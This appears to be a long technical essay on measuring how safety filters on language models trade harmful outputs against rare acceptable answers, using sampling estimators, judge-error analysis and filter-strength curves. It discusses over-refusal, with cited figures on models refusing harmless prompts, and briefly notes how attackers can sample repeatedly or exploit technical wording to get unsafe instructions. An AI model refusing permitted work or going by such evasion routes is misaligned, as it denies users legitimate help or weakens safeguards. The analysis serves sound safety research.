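The developer estimates $Z$ by averaging the weights of base-model draws. In the cleaning-products example at $\lambda = 2$, 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 1.3%. If the tokens in the clinician's text have an average log-probability of −2 and the text has a cost of 2, then $\log p(y) = -200$ and $\log q(y) \approx -203.8$, so $q(y) \approx 3 \times 10^{-89}$.

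The calculation has to use the same sampling settings as the real system. For example, many systems never sample the least likely tokens, so a text that contains one of those tokens has a probability of zero. $Z$ is harder to estimate when nearly all of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, because a few acceptable draws then account for most of the average.

### Many wordings of the same answer

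The probability of one text doesn't show how often users see an answer of that kind. A million wordings, each as likely as the clinician's, have a total probability of about $3 \times 10^{-83}$, but R as a class has a probability of 0.00022 at $\lambda = 2$. A list of known wordings therefore gives a lower bound that is too low to be useful in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that some researchers have still used one fixed text to represent a class.

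A class that depends on a single token is an exception. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a chosen token appears anywhere in a text, even if it never appears in the samples. For each sample, the method adds up the probability that the token comes next at each position, until the token first appears or the text ends. Averaging this sum over many samples gives the estimate. The rarest tokens tested had probabilities near one in a billion, and the standard errors were around 1%. But no single token identifies a blunt account of what a gas does to the lungs, so for R someone has to read or classify whole answers.

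### How many draws direct sampling takes

Direct sampling means running the system $n$ times and counting the answers that belong to the class. If the class has probability $p$, the standard error relative to $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a probability $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes about $100/p$ draws, enough to see the class about 100 times. That is about 457,000 draws for R at $\lambda = 2$, and about $10^{11}$ for an event with one chance in a billion.

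If none of $n$ independent draws belongs to the class, the 95% upper limit on the class's probability is about $3/n$. After 10,000 filtered answers without R, a developer could conclude that R has a probability of at most 0.0003, less than 3% of its ideal probability. This would establish a severe loss, but at $\lambda = 2$ there is only an 11% chance that R is absent from 10,000 answers.

A count of zero cannot show how far below $3/n$ the probability is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that such a count can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. The difference matters a great deal for a catastrophic output from a system with billions of users, but much less for R, because no individual user would see the answer in either case.

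### Sampling the base model instead

When the system samples exactly from $q$, the developer can draw from the base model and reweight. The estimate for a class $C$ is

$$\hat q(C) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i \in C} e^{-\lambda c(y_i)}}{\sum_i e^{-\lambda c(y_i)}}.$$

R makes up 1% of base-model draws, so reaching a 10% relative error takes about 10,000 draws instead of 457,000. The number of draws falls by a factor of $p(R)/q(R)$, about 46 here, so the reduction is largest for the classes that the filter suppresses most.

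This saving depends on the members of the class having similar weights. In the earlier example where only one of R's ten phrasings has zero cost, that phrasing makes up most of the accounts that survive at $\lambda = 1$ but appears in only one base-model draw in 1,000. Reweighting then takes about 74,000 draws, the same as direct sampling from the filtered system.

Like the formula for the retention ratio, this estimate requires known weights and a sampler that produces $q$. Best-of-$n$ doesn't produce $q$ because it selects by rank, but a developer can still use base-model samples to estimate how the answers rank and put the results into the exact formula for best-of-$n$. With 10,000 samples, the relative error for R is about 14% for best-of-4 but nearly 50% for best-of-16, because the formula raises the estimated shares to the $n$th power.

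For a trained model $m$, the developer can use $m(y)/p(y)$ as the weight of a base-model draw. This weight is the product of one ratio per token, so it can vary enormously between long texts, and a few draws can have most of the total weight.

### Making the class common on purpose

Base-model samples don't help much if the class is already very rare before filtering. For an acceptable class with one chance in a million, a 10% error takes 100 million draws. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a different distribution, called a proposal, that produces the class often. If the proposal is $g$ and the system of interest is $m$, the estimate is

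$$\hat m(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i \in C}\frac{m(y_i)}{g(y_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim g.$$

The weights correct for the higher frequency of the class under the proposal. The estimate is exactly right on average if $g$ can produce every text in the class that $m$ can produce.

Its error has two sources, which Yang and colleagues separate. Let $r$ be the share of proposal draws that belong to the class. Then the variance relative to $m(C)^2$ is

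$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of texts within the class. If half the draws belong to the class and their proportions are undistorted, 100 draws give a 10% error, however rare the class is under $m$. Distortion can easily undo this. Suppose R has ten equally likely phrasings under $m$, and the proposal gives one of them 91% of the class and each of the others 1%. The number of draws needed rises from 100 to about 1,700.

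A developer who draws too few samples may not notice the problem. With 20 draws from that proposal, there is a 40% chance of seeing none of the nine neglected phrasings, in which case the estimate is typically about a tenth of the true value. The observed weights within the class are then all equal, so its effective sample size looks perfect even though most of the phrasings are missing. Yang and colleagues also point out this limitation.

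### What tests on language models have found

The experiments so far concern harmful outputs or arbitrary tokens, not acceptable answers that a filter has suppressed. Wu and Hilton started with a simplified problem in which the inputs were random but the model always chose its most likely next token. They used three small language models and eight kinds of input, with 256 target tokens for each combination. The targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured from about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

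Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both did better than direct sampling. But the outputs were single tokens, and searching for unusual inputs is different from estimating how often one prompt produces an unusual answer.

Importance sampling also failed badly on some targets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) observes that it often found no example of the rarest targets and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a fit that required the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

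Angell and colleagues studied complete answers to fixed prompts by giving 313 harmful requests to five chat models and using a judge model to identify harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A test with one answer per prompt would miss rare acceptable answers just as easily.

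Their proposal distribution was an altered version of each model that produced harmful answers more often. A stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but made the weights more uneven, so they chose settings that kept the weights reasonably even. They compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with direct estimates from 10,000 samples, and report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. They also report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer.

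The evidence at that low end is weaker than it appears from these figures. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in a direct sample of 10,000, so the reference values there are very rough. In one of the main comparisons, Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the direct sample contained no harmful answer. The reference values are much better for probabilities of one in 1,000 or more.

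Yang and colleagues tested rarer events whose probabilities they could check independently. They sampled from a proposal, a copy of the model trained to make the event common, with a penalty for departing from the original. On events in which a chosen token appears, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2 proposals, however, the average 95th-percentile error for events below $10^{-7}$ was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That would be accurate enough to tell that a class has almost vanished, but not to compare two filters whose effects differ by a factor of two.

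### Spending more draws on promising beginnings

Weighted ensemble sampling needs no proposal. It samples from the unaltered model but spends more of its budget on beginnings that seem likely to lead to the rare class. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from physical simulations. It works as follows:

1. The procedure starts with $N$ empty texts, each with a weight of $1/N$, and extends each one by a few tokens.
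2. It groups partial texts that seem to have similar prospects of reaching the class.
3. It gives each group about the same number of places, fills them by copying or deleting texts within the group, and divides the group's total weight equally among them.
4. It repeats these steps until the texts are complete, then adds up the weights of those in the class.

Sequential Monte Carlo also copies and deletes partial texts when used as a filter, but it does so to choose an answer to return, while the aim here is only to estimate a probability. Changing the number of copies in a group doesn't change the group's total weight, so the estimate is right on average for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it noisy.

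In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model continued a harmless opening with a toxic story. From a direct sample of about a million stories, they estimated the probability at $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. They then ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run.

| Method | Mean estimate | Spread between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
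| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by partial toxicity score | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.79 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | $2.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 91.2% |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | $1.67 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.72 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.9% |

The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the text and the toxicity score later. It was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but its spread between runs was still larger than the probability itself. The formula for direct sampling gives a spread of about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ with the same budget, so every method in the table except this grouping did worse than direct sampling. The reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ is also uncertain, because it corresponds to about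 13 toxic stories in a million draws, which gives a relative error of about 28%. The close agreement between the best mean and the reference is partly luck.

A further test used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs. In the three categories of harm shown in the main results, the mean estimates differed from the direct estimates by 14% to 26%, less than those of either competing method. But these harmful answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so direct sampling would have found some of them with the same number of samples.

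The method's clearest advantage is that its samples remain usable when the definition of the class changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that the class became more than six times as common, estimates from the competing methods' old samples were about 60% too low, while the weighted-ensemble estimates based on internal activations were off by 1% to 2%. Reusable samples would be useful for acceptable outputs too, since developers often discover new wordings of a class or revise the safety standard after collecting samples.

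### Adapting the methods to acceptable answers

Estimating the probability of R requires a proposal that makes blunt clinical answers common, not harmful ones. A prompt that asks for the style of a toxicologist is an obvious candidate, but it could easily favor a few standard phrasings, just as prompting made texts less varied in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Mixing in draws from the original system keeps every phrasing possible, but a small sample may still miss some of them.

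The more serious kind of error is also different for coverage. Underestimating the probability of a harmful output makes a system look safer than it is, so some overestimation may be a sensible precaution, but overestimating the probability of R hides a loss of coverage. Parulekar and Liu show that which method scores best can depend on how the scoring weighs these two errors. A method that tended to overestimate won when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, while their own, less biased method won on two of the three models when the scoring penalized both errors about equally. A ranking of methods from research on harmful outputs may therefore not hold for coverage.

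Results for one prompt may not hold when it is worded differently. Angell and colleagues rewrote each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the models. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. They chose that rewording for its high estimate, so the increase isn't typical, but rewording often shifted the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for R should likewise cover several ways of asking about household cleaners.

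All of these methods except direct sampling need access to the model's probabilities or internal activations, or at least the ability to continue partial texts. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers usually has to sample many answers and count how often the output appears.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The biggest change concerns the judge. A judge of harmful answers gives a refusal a low score, so a low score doesn't mean that an answer is a toxicologist's account. For R, the judge has to decide whether an answer belongs to the class and whether it is acceptable. Let $t$ be the true probability of the class, $s$ the share of its members that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, meaning here the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as members. The apparent probability is

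$$s\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

When $t$ is much smaller than $f$, nearly everything the judge counts is a false positive. The table assumes that the judge recognizes 90% of the real accounts. R's true retention ratio at $\lambda = 2$ is 2%.

| Judge's false-positive rate | Apparent probability, ideal filter | Apparent probability, $\lambda = 2$ | Apparent retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.020% | 2% |
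| 0.01% | 1.00% | 0.030% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.12% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 1.02% | 52% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter that has nearly eliminated R appears to keep half of it. Drawing more samples reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias. To keep false positives below a tenth of the correct detections at $\lambda = 2$, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 50,000. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming this rate would take about 150,000 answers from outside the class with no false positives.

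A developer can try to correct the estimate by subtracting the errors:

$$\hat t = \frac{\text{apparent probability} - f}{s - f}.$$

If $f$ is 1% with an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, the corrected estimate is uncertain by about 0.11 percentage points, which is five times the true probability of R.

Importance sampling doesn't remove this bias, and it can make the errors more erratic. Suppose a proposal for the filter at $\lambda = 2$ produces R half the time and the usual warning, A, 10% of the time. A real account then has a weight of about 0.0004, while a warning has a weight of about 9.6. If the judge misclassifies one warning as an account, that mistake counts as much as 22,000 real accounts. Most small runs might contain no such mistake and look consistent, while an occasional run gives an enormous estimate. Agreement with direct sampling doesn't rule out such errors if both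 methods use the same judge, as they did in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

Having people check every output that the judge accepts is more reliable, and reweighting makes this practical. Among 10,000 base-model draws, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of other answers would accept about 90 real accounts and 99 other answers, leaving people about 190 texts to read. If the developer instead sampled the filtered system until it had produced as many real accounts, the judge would also accept about 4,600 other answers.

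This doesn't recover the acceptable accounts that the judge rejects. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable accounts regardless of wording, the filtered and ideal probabilities fall by the same factor, and the retention ratio doesn't change. But the ratio is wrong if the judge tends to reject accounts containing the same words that the learned cost penalizes. In the example with ten phrasings, a judge that recognized only the zero-cost phrasing would give R an estimated retention ratio of about 1.05 when $\lambda = 1$, although the true ratio is 0.12. The judge therefore needs testing on the same independently chosen examples as the filter, including the phrasings with the highest costs under the filter.

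## How does coverage change as the filter is made stronger?

A developer may know how often users see the toxicologist's account, R, at one filter strength and be considering a higher one. If the reweighting is exact, a short formula gives the effect of the change on how often users see any given output.

### Which outputs gain and which lose

The logarithm of $q(y)$ is $\log p(y) - \lambda c(y) - \log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is minus the average cost under $q$:

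$$\frac{d\log Z}{d\lambda} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}\,(-c(y)) = -\mathbb{E}_q[c].$$

Therefore

$$\frac{d\log q(y)}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_q[c] - c(y).$$

As the filter gets stronger, outputs with a cost below the current average become more likely, and those above it become less likely. The average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under $q$, so it keeps falling toward the lowest cost. Every output above the lowest cost therefore eventually starts to lose probability and never regains it.

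In the cleaning-products example, the average cost before filtering is 0.43, so even the fuller warning B, with a cost of 0.5, becomes rarer as soon as filtering begins. R can become more common at first if most answers to the prompt are unsafe. Suppose a hostile wording of the question gives the harmful instructions U a probability of 90%, the usual warning A 8%, and B and R 1% each. The average cost before filtering is then 3.6, and R becomes more common until the average falls to 2, at $\lambda \approx 0.59$, and rarer after that. At its peak, R has a probability of only 1.8%, compared with 10% under the ideal filter, and 48% of the answers are still unsafe.

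The same $\lambda$ can be too weak for one prompt and needlessly strong for another. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares training with repeated sampling for image generators, analyzes a score that marks each output as right or wrong. At the optimum, the log-odds of a correct output rise by $\lambda$ on every prompt. Reaching 99.9% acceptable outputs therefore requires $\lambda \approx 4.6$ if 91% were acceptable initially, and $\lambda \approx 10.8$ if only 2% were. Using the larger $\lambda$ on the easier prompt does no harm if the binary cost is perfect, but if the cost penalizes R, it makes R rarer there for very little extra safety.

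A developer can estimate the whole curve without training anything, by reweighting the same base-model samples at each $\lambda$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples to plot the best possible average reward for each KL divergence from the base model. It also shows that the gap between optimizing a learned reward and optimizing the true one grows with the error in the learned reward and with the strength of the optimization. But because the paper's curve tracks only average reward and KL, losing R would hardly change it.

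### The four answers from weak to strong

The last column of the table compares each row with the row above it. It gives the number of harmful answers the stronger filter prevents for each toxicologist's account it removes.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of U | Probability of R | R's share of its ideal probability | Entropy (nats) | Harmful answers prevented per account lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
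| 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 91% | 0.67 | |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.0041 | 37% | 0.39 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 14% | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.000036 | 0.00022 | 2% | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000004 | 0.04% | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Most of the reduction in the unsafe rate comes from raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, which cuts the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Going from 1 to 2 cuts it by less than 0.2 points, and almost no unsafe answers remain after that. In a million answers, going from 2 to 4 prevents 36 sets of harmful instructions but also removes 215 toxicologist's accounts.

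Once the average cost is close to zero, each further unit of $\lambda$ improves safety very little but still divides the probability of R by about 7. A developer who keeps strengthening the filter because the safety figures are still improving, even if only in the fourth decimal place, is therefore making R steadily less likely to appear.

Entropy would be a poor indicator of lost coverage. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.39, close to the ideal filter's 0.41, even though R's probability is already almost two thirds lower than under the ideal filter. The remaining unsafe answers add to the entropy and offset some of the lost variety.

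These figures assume exact sampling. Raising $n$ in best-of-n suppresses R faster, as calculated earlier, and a trained model can collapse at a much lower filter strength than its target does. When Dymetman repeated his small-model experiment with eight random base models at $\lambda = 50$, on average 99.6% of the output was acceptable, but the output distribution's total variation distance from $p^*$ was 0.70.

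### A threshold on the same cost

A hard filter with the same learned cost can do much better, but it either keeps R or removes it entirely, depending on whether R's cost is above the threshold. A threshold of 3 removes U and leaves A, B and R with exactly their ideal probabilities. A threshold of 1 removes both U and R, so no amount of sampling will produce the account.

The filter can remove the unacceptable output U and keep the rare acceptable output R only if the cost model gives R a lower cost than U. If it gave R a cost of 4.5 instead of 2, every threshold that removed U would also remove R. A graded weight would leave R some probability, but that probability would shrink faster than U's as the filter was made stronger.

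The graded weight has one advantage, which is limiting the damage when an unsafe output gets too low a score. Suppose a tenth of the harmful instructions score 2.8 instead of 4. The threshold at 3 lets all of these through, so about 1% of the answers are unsafe. Exponential weighting at $\lambda = 1$ reduces this to about 0.24%, because it still divides the weight of an output that scores 2.8 by about 16. The threshold is the better choice for a developer who trusts the ranking near it, but a developer who doesn't has a reason to accept the graded weight's damage to R.

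Is there a best score to put a threshold on? Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson answered this in 1933 for statistical tests in general. Let $f_{\text{uns}}(y)$ and $f_{\text{acc}}(y)$ be the probabilities of $y$ among unsafe and acceptable outputs. Among all filters with a given false-positive rate, the one that blocks the largest share of unsafe outputs ranks outputs by the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{f_{\text{uns}}(y)}{f_{\text{acc}}(y)}$$

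and blocks those above a cutoff, with a random choice at the cutoff if necessary. Only the ranking matters. A cost that puts outputs in the right order gives the best hard filters even if its numerical scale is badly wrong, whereas the exponential weight depends on the scale as well.

The result assumes that both distributions are known and fixed, but attackers can change the unsafe one by changing their prompts. It also treats the average false-positive rate as the quantity to control, which matters more for R. Suppose the cost model can't tell apart the texts in an unusual class, and the class contains 1% of the acceptable outputs and 5% of the unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 5, so the optimal filter blocks it before any class with a lower ratio. This removes 5% of the unsafe outputs and adds only one percentage point to the false-positive rate, but it also removes every acceptable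 output in the class. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because the cost model can't fully separate acceptable outputs from unsafe ones, but controlling the average determines which acceptable outputs are lost.

### Curves measured on text

Few published experiments vary the strength of a safety filter and also report its side effects. Most recent ones steer a model during generation, and none of the curves below shows results for a rare class of acceptable outputs separately.

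Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested one of the most direct controls on refusal. They found directions in the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model, that separate requests it should refuse from harmless ones, and then added a multiple of one direction while the model prepared its answer. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With the main safety direction, the results were:

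| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |

Increasing the filter's strength from 10 to 30 stops two more harmful answers and loses 34 harmless ones. The other ten directions, including some for requests that are merely incomplete or impossible, followed much the same pattern.

The unsteered model refused 50% of the prompts in each group only because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts that way. Half the harmless prompts were ones it had wrongly refused. Oddly, steering the model toward refusal at strength 10 halved that rate. Part of the reason may be that the model responds more normally on a second try to prompts selected for one unusual response. Comparisons between the three strengths are safer than comparisons with the unsteered model.

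Stronger steering can make a model less safe. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers two small Qwen3 models with features extracted from their activations. As the steering got stronger, refusals of unsafe requests rose to a peak and then fell to nearly zero, probably because the steering had disrupted the model's reasoning. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the larger model's refusals peaked at about 52%. Exact reweighting can't cause this kind of reversal, because strengthening the filter always lowers the probability of the output it penalizes most.

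Making steering stronger can also do little to reduce unsafe outputs. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer diffusion language models away from a collection of unsafe reference texts. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tested this method on Duo, another diffusion language model, and found that a fivefold increase in strength cut the unsafe rate only from 43.4% to 41.1%. Choosing the best of eight unsteered samples gave an unsafe rate of 33.1%.

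In the original experiments, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers from a LLaDA chat model only from 4.6% to 4.2% on one set of adversarial prompts, but it reduced refusals from 87.4% to 6.6%. A refusal is an acceptable answer to such a prompt, and it had been by far the most common one. The rate of harmful answers does not measure this loss. Yusuf and colleagues caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to the style of an answer, so some answers not counted as refusals could be refusals in unfamiliar wording.

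*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) reports a more familiar trade-off for a detector that reads a vision-language model's internal signals. Raising the detector's threshold reduced false refusals but let more unsafe requests through. The trade-off was much sharper for one of the four kinds of unsafe request than for the other three, a difference that a single average would have hidden. The paper sets the threshold at 0.4 on validation data to keep false refusals low. It breaks down its results by kind of unsafe request, but a test for R would need the same breakdown for acceptable requests.

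Experiments that vary the KL penalty in training rarely measure both safety and variety. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), which rewards a model for confident answers, lowering the penalty from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the rate of successful defenses against attacks from 93.6% to 98.3%. General ability was also best at 0.005, but it is weak evidence about rare answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) measures variety in planning tasks and finds that a stronger penalty preserves it but lowers training accuracy.

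*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an older and often cited paper, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. The chat version's customer profiles resembled each other, its biographies of the computer scientist Grace Hopper fell into a few clusters, and its choices of the next token had lower entropy. The paper tested only one pair of models on a handful of prompts, and calculated entropy over only the five most likely tokens. The chat version had also been trained to be helpful and hold a conversation, so the loss of diversity can't be attributed to safety training alone, and two models are too few to show how diversity changes as the filter is made stronger. Some of the variety in a base model is also bad text. In a similar comparison for Llama-3, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the base model was 3.15 times as diverse, but the aligned model scored 5.95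 times as high on quality.

### Curves measured on images

Filter strength can be varied more cleanly in image generators, because many have an explicit guidance scale. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and negative guidance subtracts a multiple of the direction that leads toward a forbidden concept such as nudity. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed multiple is hard to set. If it is too small, adversarial prompts still get through, and if it is too large, the picture drifts from the prompt or acquires artifacts. A fixed multiple can also distort harmless details when the forbidden concept is absent. The paper's method applies the subtraction only when the estimated presence of the concept exceeds a set level, and subtracts more as the excess grows.

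*Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that raising a fixed scale from 7.5 to 20 made attacks less successful but increased the FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, from 107 to 153. It also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 0.313 to 0.277. When a vision-language model guided the negative prompts during generation, the same increase in scale left the CLIP score almost unchanged. *SP-Guard* (2025) compares each filtered image with the one the unfiltered model would have produced. It reports about the same safety as the strongest setting of an older method, with images that stay closer to the originals. This comparison comes closer to measuring retention, but its result is still an average.

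FID has the same weakness. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) comes closer to measuring coverage with a path-planning task. With weak constant guidance, some paths still went through walls, and with strong guidance, the planner kept returning nearly the same path. A safe but unusual route would be among the first that the planner stopped returning.

A lower unsafe rate isn't always better. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tests a method for steering an image model away from Van Gogh's style, and includes a reference sample that represents the ideal result. The measured style rate is 40.9% with no steering and 23.8% for the reference. A filter that lowered the rate to 10% would look better than the reference, but it would probably have removed images that belong in the target.

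The slope of any of these curves also depends on who or what judges the images. In *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), five annotators labeled 1,000 images from each method without knowing which method had made them. When an existing safeguard was combined with SGF, a competing control method, an automatic nudity detector flagged 29.7% of the images as unsafe and the annotators flagged 44.1%. When the paper's own method replaced SGF, the detector flagged 16.9% and the annotators 15.3%. The improvement is 13 percentage points by the detector and 29 by the annotators, so a developer weighing it against lost images could decide differently depending on the judge.

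### Choosing an operating point

Let $H$ be the harm from one unsafe answer and $L$ the loss when a toxicologist's account goes missing. A small increase in $\lambda$ is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the loss it causes. By the derivative rule, U falls at the rate $q(U)(4 - \mathbb{E}_q[c])$ and R at the rate $q(R)(2 - \mathbb{E}_q[c])$. With the average cost close to zero, the developer should stop when

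$$4H\,q(U) = 2L\,q(R), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(18\,\frac{H}{L}\right).$$

If a harmful answer is as bad as a lost account, the best filter strength is 1.45, and R keeps 6% of its ideal probability. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad, the best strength is about 3.75, and R keeps 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in the relative harm makes R about ten times rarer.

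This calculation counts only R as a loss. If each missing fuller warning, B, matters as much as a missing account, the best strength at 100 to 1 drops from 3.75 to about 1.9. R then keeps around 2%, mostly because of the value placed on B. A developer who leaves B out because they see it as just a longer version of the usual warning will choose a much stronger filter.

Choosing $\lambda$ carefully brings little benefit at 100 to 1. The best exponential filter is better than a filter that deletes both R and U by the equivalent of about three accounts per million answers, whereas the threshold at 3 is better than that deletion filter by about 11,000.

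For a real filter, the developer can compare two measured settings. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one version of its training objective lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 3.59 percentage points compared with another, but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 3.84 points. The paper calls this a net loss if the two errors count equally. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the safer version is preferable if a harmful answer is at least 1.07 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If only one prompt in 100 is harmful, this threshold rises to about 106. For Gemma, the same calculation for an increase in strength from 10 to 30 gives thresholds of 17 and about 1,700, but these are imprecise because they rest on a difference of only two harmful answers in 100.

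Test sets of this kind contain far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does, so the rates would need measuring again. But the mix of prompts matters as much as the values of $H$ and $L$, and a chart of refusal rates doesn't show that mix.

### Severe harms and unusual needs

The case for a strong filter is better than the tiny absolute gains suggest. Going from $\lambda = 2$ to $\lambda = 4$ loses six accounts for each harmful answer it prevents, which is worthwhile if instructions for gassing a person are more than six times as bad as a missing account. An attacker can also ask repeatedly. At $\lambda = 1$, about 1,600 attempts give a 95% chance of getting the instructions, and that many are easy to automate. At $\lambda = 2$, it takes about 83,000. A person who doesn't get a good answer can often look elsewhere, but a poisoning can't be undone. For harms that could kill many people,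 almost any loss of rare answers would be acceptable if the stronger filter reduced the risk.

The objection is that the sum counts 215 missing accounts as the same loss no matter who misses them. The people who need unusual answers tend to be the same people each time, such as the nurse who has to explain things bluntly, the speaker of a minority dialect, or the patient whose case doesn't fit the standard advice. Most users lose nothing when the filter gets stronger, because the usual warning becomes slightly more common. A minority therefore bears the loss, while everyone shares the safety gain. $L$ is also not always small. Someone who has already breathed the gas may need the toxicologist's account more than the usual warning, and withholding it can cause an injury.

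Both arguments seem right, but they bear on different decisions. If R and U lie on the same exponential curve, a modest concern about harm justifies losing nearly all of R, and giving more weight to people with unusual needs lowers the best $\lambda$ only slowly. Counting a lost account ten times as much lowers it by only 1.15. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument for removing the two units of penalty wrongly assigned to R than for weakening the filter.

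## How can a filter remove unsafe outputs and keep rare acceptable ones?

The toxicologist's account, R, loses probability because its learned cost is two units too high, so the most direct remedy is to correct the cost. Other remedies change how developers train the generator, how the system chooses among samples, or how much it relies on a single model.

### More labels where the cost is unsure

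R makes up 1% of base-model answers in the cleaning-products example, so collecting 300 accounts at random means labeling about 30,000 answers. It is much cheaper to score those answers automatically and have people label only the ones with a cost between 1 and 3, which in this example are just the 300 accounts. Even a few labels may help a lot. In the dialect experiment by Kim, Choi and Kim, about 40 dialect prompts nearly closed the gap in false positives.

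Choosing examples for their high cost misses unsafe answers that score near zero, so some of the labels should go to a random sample of low-cost answers. The new acceptable examples also need to be matched with similar unsafe ones. If nearly all the technical texts in the training set are acceptable, the cost model may learn to treat toxicological vocabulary as a sign of safety. Labelers who can judge a clinical account will also cost more than ordinary crowdworkers.

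### Calibration by class

If the cost model makes the same error on every text in a class, a developer can correct the scores without retraining the model. Suppose a third of the harmful instructions, U, are as technical as R, and the developer subtracts 2 from the cost of every technical text. At $\lambda = 1$, R returns to slightly more than its ideal probability. But the cost of the technical harmful instructions also falls from 4 to 2, which raises the share of unsafe answers from 0.19% to 0.59%.

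The correction works better if it also stretches the scale. With the formula $c' = 2(c-2)$ for technical texts, R scores 0, the technical instructions still score 4, and the unsafe share stays at 0.19%. Fitting the stretch requires labeled examples of both acceptable and unsafe technical texts, and it works only if the original scores separate them. The system also has to recognize technical texts at run time. An attacker who knows that technical language can lower a text's score can ask for it.

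In 2022, OpenAI reweighted the filtered training images for DALL·E 2, an early example of using weights to undo a filter's bias. The simplest correction would weight each group by its original frequency divided by its frequency after filtering. For caption words, the weights would be about 1.16 for "woman", which the filters had cut more, and 1.06 for "man".

Such weights restore the average for a group but not the balance within it. If a filter had removed 90% of the pictures of female executives, a weight of 1.16 would restore them to only about 12% of their original frequency. It could not restore any kind of picture the filter had removed completely. Applying the same idea to outputs would multiply the weight of technical texts by about 7, which is almost the same as subtracting 2 from their penalty. This would also make harmful technical instructions more likely.

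### No penalty below a threshold

A safety filter has no reason to distinguish A, the usual warning, from B, the fuller one. A developer can remove such distinctions by subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from the cost and replacing negative results with zero:

$$c_\tau(y) = \max(0,\ c(y) - \tau).$$

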